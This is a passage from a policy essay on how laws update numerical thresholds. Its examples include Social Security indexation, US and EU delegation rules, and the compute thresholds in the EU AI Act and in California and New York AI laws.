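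The word "exceptionally" is the main obstacle. The drafters expected few models above the threshold to be harmless, but an outdated threshold makes such models common. If the Commission accepted every sound argument, exemptions would become routine, so it may require developers to show something distinctive about their model beyond its distance from the frontier. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a refusal, but EU judges usually overturn complex technical assessments only for manifest error. The *ByteDance* ruling on similar wording in the Digital Markets Act also suggests they would demand strong evidence.

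During that case the developer could also ask the judges to disapply the 10^25 threshold as disproportionate. This argument is less likely to succeed under EU law than under *Chastleton*. In *Jippes* (2001), a challenge to the EU's ban on vaccinating livestock against foot-and-mouth disease, the Court of Justice held that a measure's legality cannot depend on hindsight about how well it worked. Judges ask whether the lawmakers' assessment was manifestly wrong given what they knew at the time, and a threshold just below GPT-4 was defensible in 2023. The German duty to correct would not help the developer either, because national constitutional rules do not override an EU regulation.

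The developer's remaining option would be to sue the Commission for failing to update the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary", which gives the Commission a good deal of discretion. A company can normally bring such a case only over a measure addressed to it or of direct and individual concern to it, and a new threshold would apply to every developer. The *Illumina* judgment, which left the merger thresholds to the lawmakers, also weighs against such a suit.

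## How can a law let its own numbers change?

Judges seldom set aside an outdated number, and agencies cannot change one without authority, so lawmakers do best to plan for changes in the underlying facts when they write the number. They can tie it to a published series, name an event that changes it, let an agency or expert panel set it, or set a date for its review or repeal.

### Indexation

Indexation adjusts a number automatically by a published series such as prices or wages. A statistical office publishes the series and an agency does the multiplication, so the number changes on time even if the legislature is busy or divided. The hard decision is which series to choose at the start, because that determines what the adjustment keeps constant. The US merger threshold, for example, follows national product and has therefore risen faster than prices.

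The best-known failure of indexation occurred in Social Security, the US public pension system. Before 1972, officials looked up a new retiree's monthly benefit in a table based on average past wages. The table changed only when Congress raised it, which it did from time to time to offset inflation. When prices rose faster in the late 1960s, Congress acted more often. Some critics complained that the increases exceeded inflation, and others that retirees lost purchasing power while waiting for them. Both groups could support automatic adjustment. In 1972 Congress provided that benefits would rise with consumer prices whenever prices had gone up by at least 3% since the last increase.

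For people who had already retired, this worked as intended. New retirees gained twice from inflation, which raised both the wages used to calculate their pensions and the amounts in the table that converted those wages into a pension. The Social Security Administration's *Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976)* calls this a "double-indexing error".

A simplified example shows how the error could stay hidden. The table replaced a larger share of low wages than of high ones, so suppose that a 1% rise in average wages added only half a percent to a new pension. Then:

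growth of new pensions ≈ growth of prices + 0.5 × growth of wages

If prices rise by 2% a year and wages by 4%, new pensions also rise by 4%, and the formula seems sound. If prices and wages both rise by 8%, new pensions rise by 12%. After ten years at those rates, a new pension would have gone from 42% of a worker's final wage to about 60%.

The financing of the 1972 law assumed that wages would grow about twice as fast as prices, roughly as they had in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s, inflation averaged nearly 8%, and wages grew more slowly than prices. The Social Security Administration reports that the share of final wages replaced by the pension of an average earner retiring at 65 rose from 34% in 1970 to 42% in 1974, partly because Congress voted to raise benefits. Projections from the time showed the share reaching 60% by 2020 under the 1972 formula, with some low-paid workers receiving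 more in retirement than they had earned at work. Those projections were too low, since the share would have reached 70% by about 2000 under the economic assumptions of 1994.

In early 1974, the program's trustees reported a serious long-term deficit. An advisory council and two expert panels agreed that Congress needed a new formula, though not on which one. President Ford proposed a solution in June 1976, but Congress adjourned for the elections before finishing its review. President Carter proposed the same basic method in May 1977 and signed the correction that December.

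The new law separated the two adjustments. Officials now restate a worker's past earnings at current wage levels and pay 90% of the lowest band of those earnings, 32% of the middle band and 15% of the highest. Prices affect the pension only after that. Experts had disagreed about whether to use wages for the first step. *The Unresolved OASDI Decoupling Issue*, an actuarial paper from 1977, describes two competing proposals. One panel preferred prices, which would have let pensions shrink as a share of wages whenever wages outgrew prices. The choice is still debated, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024) analyzes options for changing it.

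When Congress corrected the error, it deliberately cut pensions for new retirees by about 10% from the level expected for 1979. It left people born before 1917 under the old formula and phased in the cut for those born from 1917 to 1921. Two people with similar careers who were born days apart could therefore receive quite different pensions, and retirees with the lower pensions were still petitioning Congress in the 1990s. An error in an index grows every year without a vote, and the people who benefit come to rely on it.

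### Trigger clauses

The 3% condition in the 1972 pension law was a trigger clause, because a price rise of 2.9% left pensions unchanged. A trigger can respond immediately, but how reliable it is depends on who controls the event that sets it off. The reset in the fuel program depended on EPA's own waivers, so EPA could postpone it by waiving slightly less.

Lawmakers can avoid that problem by letting someone outside the agency start a review. Under one provision of the Clean Air Act, a state governor can apply to EPA for a review of the agency's standards for new industrial plants. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, found no other provision of this kind among the statutes they listed for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure.

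Companies ask the Federal Aviation Administration for exemptions from rules that do not suit new technology such as drones, and its staff informally treat many similar requests as a sign that a rule is out of date. The requests also supply data for writing a better rule. They do not help staff identify rules that are too lax, since no company asks for an exemption from such a rule.

To write a trigger, lawmakers have to guess how their factual premise will fail. If it fails in another way, the event they named never occurs and the number stays the same.

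### Agency rulemaking

A legislature can instead give an agency the power to set the number. In the United States, the agency must usually respond to public comments on its proposal before it publishes a final rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, estimates that the process up to the final rule takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds months.

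An agency can skip the notice, the comments or the waiting period for "good cause", meaning that following those steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It may then issue an interim rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments, as the Commerce Department did for its October 2023 limits on AI chips. Courts read the exception narrowly, so an agency cannot count on it for routine updates. Congress can remove the uncertainty by shortening the procedure in the statute or setting a deadline for the new number.

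The wording of the statute that grants the power matters as much as the procedure. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the definition as reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended that deference. The statute told the department to set efficiency standards for small motors but did not expressly let it define them, so a similar definition would be easier to challenge today.

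An express power can also be too narrow. *Legal Considerations* warns that an agency with authority to update a compute threshold might be unable to consider anything but compute, even after a technological breakthrough. Congress created a similar obstacle when it wrote MTOPS into the export-control law of 1997.

### What the US Constitution allows

Congress may not hand over its legislative power, but it may let others set a number if it tells them how. The leading case is *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Tariff Act of 1922 let the President raise or lower an import duty by up to half to make up the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President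 to follow.

The test is easy to pass. The Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In 2019 Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent for a stricter rule, under which Congress would make all the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Some lawyers expected the Court to adopt it.

The Court kept the old test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The commission recalculates the share every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had to set the rate itself or at least cap it. The Court held, six to three, that no numerical limit was necessary. The statute requires the commission to raise what is "sufficient" for purposes that Congress described, which rules out raising too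 much as well as too little.

Congress must still give an agency more guidance when it grants the agency more power. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute that told an agency to revise a threshold, for a stated purpose and within a defined program, would probably satisfy both requirements.

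Congress cannot keep a veto over executive decisions for itself alone. For almost fifty years it wrote laws that let one or both of its chambers cancel them by a simple vote. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983), immigration officials had suspended the deportation of a student from Kenya whose visa had expired, but the House of Representatives voted to reverse them, as the statute allowed. The Supreme Court held that a vote that changes a person's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and present it to the President.

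Congress can still require an agency to report a new number and wait before applying it, as it did for supercomputer exports, because the delay only gives Congress time to pass a law. Since 1996, Congress has also had a faster procedure for canceling recent rules by law. The President must sign the cancellation or Congress must override a veto, so the procedure is mostly useful just after a change of administration.

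### A delegated act in the EU

The EU gives each half of its legislature a veto over delegated acts. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law that delegates power to the Commission must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and the Commission may change only the law's "non-essential elements". Article 97 of the AI Act governs the Commission's use of its power to change the compute threshold.

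The European Commission's *Article 97* (current web version) sets out the steps. The Commission drafts the change and must consult experts chosen by each member state, following principles in the Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2016). It also normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.

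Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend it. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both say they will not object. A new threshold therefore takes up to three months after adoption to enter into force, or six with an extension, in addition to the time the Commission spends preparing it.

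The power runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before the end. It then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time, although acts already in force remain valid.

The Commission cannot use the power to change essential elements of the law. In a 2010 resolution, summarized on the EU lawmaking website Parltrack, Parliament treated an element as non-essential if the legislature considered it so. The Court of Justice decided in 2012 that whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review. It annulled rules on border patrols at sea because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. By this test, the Commission can replace 10^25 with another figure, as Article 51 provides, but it could not abolish the category of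 systemic-risk models or create new duties for their developers.

Parliament and the Council seldom use their vetoes. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, counted those cast between 2006 and 2016, under the current system and the one before it. Parliament vetoed 13 measures, less than 0.8% of those it received, and the Council vetoed 14, or 0.2%. Kaeding and Stack suspect that the threat of a veto matters more than the vote, because the Commission prefers to settle objections privately rather than lose in public. The counts fit that explanation, but they would also be low if most members never read the measures.

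For a threshold, the more important limit is that a veto can only stop a change, so Parliament and the Council cannot use it to revise the number if the Commission proposes nothing.

### Expert recommendations

Lawmakers who want to keep the final decision can ask experts to recommend a number. The experts may work quickly, but the legislature can take as long as it likes to act on their advice. When the pension fund was running out of money, Congress replaced the pension formula about three years after the advisory council began work. It repealed the formula for doctors' fees 14 years after its advisers recommended repeal.

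Recommendations are followed more often when the experts are independent and publish their findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to make rules. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics complained that the government had resisted the board's advice. By one official count, the board has issued well over 10,000 safety recommendations, and regulators and others have carried out more than 80% of them. That rate somewhat overstates how well the method would work for statutory thresholds, because the board often recommends specific repairs, and a fatal crash creates pressure to act that a gradually outdated threshold does not.

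Congress can also write a law so that changes take effect unless it votes to reject them. It closed military bases this way. An independent commission drew up a list of bases, and once the President approved the list, it took effect unless both chambers voted to reject all of it. Members could not bargain over single bases. Congress never rejected a list in the five rounds of closures from 1988 to 2005.

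### Reviews at fixed intervals

A legislature can also order an agency to reconsider a rule every few years, whether or not anybody has complained. In principle this catches numbers that are too high as well as too low, but many reviews happen late or not at all.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 American initiatives for reconsidering existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They looked for programs that had committed in advance to a review and also gathered new evidence for it. Only five qualified, covering air pollution, transport accidents, approved medicines, and the nutritional needs of people and of animals. More than half of the 32 failed the simpler test of having actually operated and changed substantive rules. Six of the programs that failed were promises to review rules every two, three or five years,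 and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them.

Some other agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff could not recall using them to revise any rule.

The air pollution program is an example of serious review. In 1977 Congress told EPA to re-examine its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA often missed the deadline and began some reviews only after a court order, but it eventually reviewed the limits for all six, tightening some and relaxing others. For soot and dust, the reviews changed the measure as well as the number. EPA first limited all airborne particles, then those under 10 micrometers across, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest did the most harm. Congress also funded research for the next review. McCray and his co-authors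 point out that nobody has much reason to fund research on a question that regulators have permanently closed.

In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. The researchers also found that pressure for the programs came from outside the agencies, whose staff were reluctant to reopen old disputes.

Bennear and Wiener reached similar conclusions a decade later from documents and interviews with agency staff. They list 23 statutory provisions that set a review interval, from one year to eight, and another 23 that leave the timing to the agency. Agencies carried out reviews more regularly when the statute set an interval, partly because other parties can sometimes sue over a missed deadline. The fuel program's review clause calls for "periodic reviews" without saying how often, and EPA treats part of the clause as void because it refers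 to a subsection that does not exist.

Even when a law sets a fixed interval for reviews, they may be late or do little to improve the rules. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, agencies must review rules that heavily burden small businesses within ten years of issuing them. The workplace safety agency told interviewers that it was still working through its backlog of first reviews. Some officials at other agencies called these reviews a box-ticking exercise, and none named them as a main source of better rules. EPA must review its limits on toxic emissions every eight years, but it did not revise its 1998 limits for paper mills until 2012.

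Neither survey measured whether revised rules worked better than the old ones, and agencies may have done reviews that the researchers could not trace. Still, agency staff told Bennear and Wiener that reviews work better when standing teams follow the evidence continuously, and that reviews improve rules more often where the science or technology is changing. EPA found its five-year deadline for air pollution reviews easier to manage once it no longer started each one from scratch.

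Reviews also take staff away from other work, and companies that expect a rule to be relaxed may put off complying with it. But opponents may accept a rule more readily if they know they can reopen it. Bennear and Wiener would therefore set shorter intervals between reviews where conditions change faster and longer ones where instability does more harm. Lawmakers have not chosen intervals this way. Twelve of the 23 provisions set a five-year interval, and statutes typically give no reason for the period.

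### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a law or rule expires on a set date unless someone renews it. This gives its supporters a strong reason to review it. The Farm Bill, which authorizes US agricultural and nutrition programs, is due for renewal every five years, though Congress often takes six or seven. The Agriculture Department prepares rigorous evaluations for each renewal because programs could otherwise lapse.

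A deadline can force lawmakers to vote without making them reconsider the number. Congress renewed the preclearance rules of the Voting Rights Act in 2006 but kept the old coverage formula. Lawmakers who think a lapse would be worse than an outdated number have good reason to extend the old text unchanged.

The opposite danger is that a useful rule disappears because nobody had time to review it. In January 2021 the US health department issued a regulation under which most of its rules would expire unless it assessed them every ten years. Broughel, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors deregulation, estimated that the benefits would far outweigh the costs, although he thought it could make sense to exempt certain kinds of rules. The next administration withdrew the regulation in 2022 before it took effect, so nobody knows how many rules would have lapsed.

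### The tools compared

| Tool | Who decides | How fast | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexation | Nobody, once the law is in force | Every year or quarter | The series is wrong, and the error grows until the legislature acts |
| Trigger clause | Whoever causes or measures the event | At once, or after a review | The event never occurs, or the agency avoids it |
| US agency rule | The agency, within its statute | Months to years; days for an interim rule | Delay, lawsuits or unclear authority |
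| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Preparation, then up to three or six months | The Commission proposes nothing |
| Expert recommendation | The legislature | 3 years for pensions, 14 for doctors' fees | The legislature does not act on it |
| Review at fixed intervals | The agency, sometimes under a court order | The interval plus any delay | The review is late or perfunctory |
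| Sunset clause | The legislature, or the agency for its own rules | On the expiry date | Renewal without a fresh look, or an accidental lapse |

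## How do AI laws provide for revising their thresholds, and has it worked?

Most legislators who wrote compute thresholds into AI laws expected the numbers to become outdated and provided some way to revise them. The EU lets the European Commission change its threshold by delegated act. California considered giving a similar power to a state agency, then to its attorney general, but settled for yearly recommendations from its technology department. None of these provisions has yet led to a changed threshold.

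### What Article 51(3) requires

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission must also supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators, so it can add other measures of capability alongside compute. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are the paragraph's examples of developments that might call for a change.

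The word "shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when that duty arises. The paragraph sets no date for a first review and does not require the Commission to publish a finding that the threshold is still right. It also does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down, so the Commission could defend raising it, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

The first fixed date is about the end of October 2028, when the Commission must report on its delegated powers. The threshold will be almost five years old by then.

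A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations or will do so. If developers comply, the Commission has a list of the models above the threshold, whereas outsiders such as Epoch AI can only estimate which models those are.

### Pressure for a higher number

France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025, just before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would present its plan for an update to national governments on September 18, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

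The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. It had a good reason, since a delegated act needs no new legislation and would not have to wait for a large package to pass. But unlike the threshold, the package had a deadline that forced everyone involved to act.

### Three ways to update the threshold

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, had also recruited 15 outside experts to study how to classify general-purpose models. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) covered the compute threshold. Its four authors include Lennart Heim, who had defended compute thresholds with Koessler the year before, and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

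They argued that the threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because algorithmic progress makes it increasingly hard to track a fixed level of capability. By that standard, 10^25 is too low, since it also covers models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended 10^26 and compared three ways of keeping the threshold up to date.

The simplest method is a formula that ties the threshold to the largest known training run, such as a tenth of it. That run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the formula would give 5 × 10^25, half the figure the same researchers recommended. In December 2023, when the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, the formula would have given 5 × 10^24, half the threshold that negotiators chose.

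A formula can update a threshold without a decision by officials, but a developer starting a training run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished. A leading company could also move the threshold for everyone by publishing or withholding its compute figures. The formula also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

The second option is a review at fixed intervals, with consultation of industry and technical experts. A threshold set this way has to remain suitable until the next review. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they grow by the square root of that in six months:

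√4 = 2 to √5 ≈ 2.2

Regulators who want to cover the same number of models throughout a six-month period would therefore have to allow for a doubling when they set the threshold. Companies that know the review dates could also time their projects and disclosures around them.

The third option is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could change the threshold whenever the evidence justified it. Erben and colleagues tentatively preferred this option. A permanent staff would develop expertise that a committee meeting only occasionally lacks, and could respond quickly to a breakthrough. The disadvantages are the cost of the staff and uncertainty for developers, who might become covered after an unexpected change.

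Their summary also recommends reviews twice a year. The two recommendations fit together if permanent staff follow the evidence continuously and normally announce decisions on scheduled dates, with an emergency procedure for surprises. The study also suggests a minimum period between changes and, because a large training run takes two to six months, that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of where the threshold is heading.

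EPA's experience with its air pollution reviews supports the preference for permanent staff. But changing the threshold twice a year would be difficult under the AI Act. The consultations and the three-month objection period for a delegated act would leave at most two months of each half-year to study the evidence and draft the change. Reviews every six months are feasible if most of them leave the threshold unchanged.

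### What a review would look at

Erben and colleagues would base each review on the number of models above the threshold, the capability gains in recent models, and evidence of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The number of models is the easiest of these to measure but the hardest to predict. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Epoch AI's count in mid-2025 was 33, close to the bottom of that range.

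They would also use the results of evaluations. If tests of models above the threshold repeatedly found little risk, the regulator should raise the threshold. The number would then be based on evidence about danger, which it lacked in 2023. But the results could only justify an increase, because the evaluations would not cover models below the threshold.

When developers reach frontier capabilities with less compute, the researchers would first use other tools, such as designating individual models. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also cover many older models. Legislators might then have to add a condition about when a model was developed, which would complicate the law.

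Evidence about efficiency is the weakest of the three, because experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues are too expensive to run at the scale of a frontier model. Erben and colleagues asked whether the authorities could set aside money for such experiments. A regulator that did so would have better evidence on efficiency than companies now publish.

Revising the number would not help if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that takes little compute. Capabilities would rise while total compute stayed about the same, and a threshold low enough to cover the improved models would also cover a great many others. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this when they wrote, but OpenAI's GPT-5, which took less compute than GPT-4.5, has since provided a partial example. The researchers acknowledged that such advice quickly becomes outdated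 and that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

### What the Commission did in 2026

In February 2026, the European Commission's priorities for carrying out the AI Act included a review of the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes the ranking, which comes from an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission put the rules of procedure for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models first and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

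That order matters because the Commission uses such criteria to designate models below the threshold. If it raised the threshold first, more models would fall below it, and the Commission would have to rely more on designation before it had updated the criteria.

An update was on the list, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported on April 9, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to one. He also reported that governments and experts had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market while staying predictable for companies.

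### The July 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act that summer through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). None of its 43 numbered changes alters Article 51, which sets the threshold. The Omnibus rewrites the provision on delegated powers to add two new ones, but it keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold, with the same right of objection for Parliament and the Council.

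The same amendments also postponed a deadline whose premise had failed. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. That date assumed that European standards bodies would have written the technical standards companies need in order to comply by then. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to apply the rules. Parliament and the Council moved the date to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

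EU legislators adopted the change less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, which is fast for EU legislation. If they had missed the August deadline, companies would have had to follow rules without the standards that explained them. An outdated compute threshold covers a few more models each month, but the Commission faces no comparable deadline for updating it.

The legislators did set a deadline for a delegated act elsewhere in the Act. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where existing product safety laws already give enough protection to justify limiting the Act's own requirements. A similar deadline in Article 51(3) would have required the Commission to decide whether the 10^25 threshold still suits its purpose.

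A new paragraph may help indirectly by requiring the EU to give adequate resources to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The amendments' preamble also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The continuous assessment that Erben and colleagues preferred would depend on such staff. But the duty to provide resources is subject to the normal budget process, so the amendments do not guarantee the money.

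### Enforcement with the old number

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties did. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Before August 2026, a developer with an unremarkable model slightly above 10^25 operations had duties but could not be fined for failing to meet them.

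Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the first requests for information about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, adds that about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

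Ten companies is close to the 12 developers that Epoch AI had found above the threshold by mid-2025, and to the "handful" that the Commission had in mind in 2024. So far, the outdated threshold does not seem to have overwhelmed the AI Office. This may be because the number of companies has grown much more slowly than the number of models, or because officials start with the leading developers. The second explanation would be worse for smaller developers, who would still have to meet duties that the regulator has no time to check.

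The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024. Some delay is defensible, because developers began notifying the Commission only in August 2025 and its advisers disagree with other experts about whether to raise or lower the threshold. But governments and experts had asked for a change by the summer of 2025, and the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets it at 10^25. A new number adopted in early December 2026 would take effect three months later, in March 2027, or sooner if Parliament and the Council both said they would not object.

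### California's first attempt

Between August 2024 and September 2025, California's legislature considered three updating provisions, each of which gave officials less power to change the law on their own than the one before. The first was added to SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024 without one. The original draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

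This was close to a threshold in effective compute, with 2024 as the base year. As methods improved, the bill would have covered models trained with fewer operations, without amendment. But a developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could not have looked up whether it was covered. It would have had to predict, from general tests, how its model compared with a hypothetical model from 2024.

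The final version, which the legislature passed in August 2024, dropped the comparison and would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds by regulation by January 1, 2027, and update them every year after that. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until it acted.

Governor Newsom vetoed the final version of the bill in September 2024, so its updating power was never used. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on size and cost and could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous. He also wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The updating power addressed the second concern better than the first, because the agency could have changed the compute threshold but could not have replaced compute as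 the measure.

### How SB 53 lost its updating power

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially included a similar power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 draft, which defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general would define the term by regulation and could update the definition every year. The 10^26 definition would apply until the first regulation appeared.

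Under the draft, the attorney general could have raised the threshold as the largest training runs grew, but could not have extended the definition to companies with fewer resources or to those significantly behind the frontier, such as a small company with an efficient and dangerous model. If companies in either group began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal, and the legislature would have decided.

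Amendments of September 5, 2025 removed the attorney general's power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Others removed mandatory outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. The committee's analysis does not identify who objected to the attorney general's power in particular.

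Companies may have gained less from this change than they expected. The draft already barred the attorney general from extending the law to smaller developers, so the deletion mainly removed the faster way to exempt companies that are no longer at the frontier. Opponents could still have worried that a future attorney general would interpret "the frontier" broadly.

### California's yearly recommendations

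The enacted law requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions but doesn't let it change them. Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

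The threshold's purpose is clearer here than in the EU's provision. If the number has to pick out models at the frontier, it should rise as the frontier advances. The instruction helps little with a distilled model that is dangerous but well behind the frontier. The July draft required a report to the legislature about such risks, but the instructions for the yearly review have no equivalent.

The department must take five things into account:

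- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before they train or release a model that the definition covers them
- how simple it is to decide whether the definition covers a developer or model
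- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three considerations are the usual arguments for compute thresholds, so a department that follows the list closely is likely to keep compute as the measure and adjust the number, even if it finds that compute has become a worse guide to capability. Accuracy is covered only by the general instruction that the definitions should reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

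The California department took public comments through an online form until June 1, 2026. It asked people not to send confidential information and reserved the right to publish responses with the senders' names. This makes the review transparent, but companies could not use the form to disclose how much compute their unreleased models require, whereas the EU's AI Office receives such figures through its notifications. The department's usual work is approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects.

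The first report is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. Even if the report is prompt, a bill passed in 2027 to change the threshold would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. Interpolating between Epoch AI's median forecasts gives about 60 models above 10^26 operations by then, twice as many as at the start of 2027.

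California's legislature can ignore the department's recommendations, just as Congress could ignore its advisers on doctors' fees. The annual reports make this harder to do quietly, because each one will show whether legislators acted on the last. A stronger provision would put the recommendation into effect unless the legislature voted against it, as Congress arranged for military base closures.

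### New York and the revoked federal order

New York's legislature quickly changed the definitions in its RAISE Act by ordinary statute. The version it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The distillation clause covered models that the compute threshold could miss, without changing that threshold.

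Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. The revision took only about three months because it was part of the deal for her signature, so it is weak evidence that legislators will revisit the threshold once that kind of leverage is gone.

The only federal arrangement that has begun and ended is the one in Executive Order 14110. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly, and it set a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary did so. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting regulation that kept the same figure for models, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost 15 months after President Biden signed it.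 The Secretary had clear authority over the definition but never issued a new one, though there was little reason to hurry because no model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

| Provision | Who could change the number | Deadline for a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Secretary of Commerce | None | No new definition before the order was revoked |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) (2024) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None | Still 10^25 |
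| California SB 1047, final version (2024) | Government Operations Agency | January 1, 2027, then yearly | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general | January 1, 2027, then yearly | Power removed before passage |
| California SB 53, as enacted (2025) | The legislature, on the department's advice | Yearly for the advice, none for the legislature | Still 10^26 |

Only two California provisions combined the power to change a threshold with a date for using that power, and neither became law. The arrangements that took effect either gave an official the power without a date or set a date for advice that the legislature does not have to follow.

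## Would a different kind of threshold need less revision?

No updating provision in an AI law has yet produced a new compute threshold, which is a reason to look for a measure that would go out of date more slowly. Researchers and legislators have proposed measuring what a model can do, how close its training run comes in size to the largest one, how big its developer is, or how much its training cost. Each proposal replaces the premise that compute tracks danger with another that can also fail.

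### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold would cover any model that reaches a set score on a test of some dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software. It would measure the ability lawmakers care about instead of the computation used to train the model. US law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which laboratories check. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk tests promising, but doubt that anyone yet knows which tests to trust.

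A threshold based on test scores assumes that a score will mean the same thing next year as it does today. The recent history of coding tests counts against this assumption. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model had to write a fix without seeing the checks used to evaluate it, and companies across the industry reported their models' scores.

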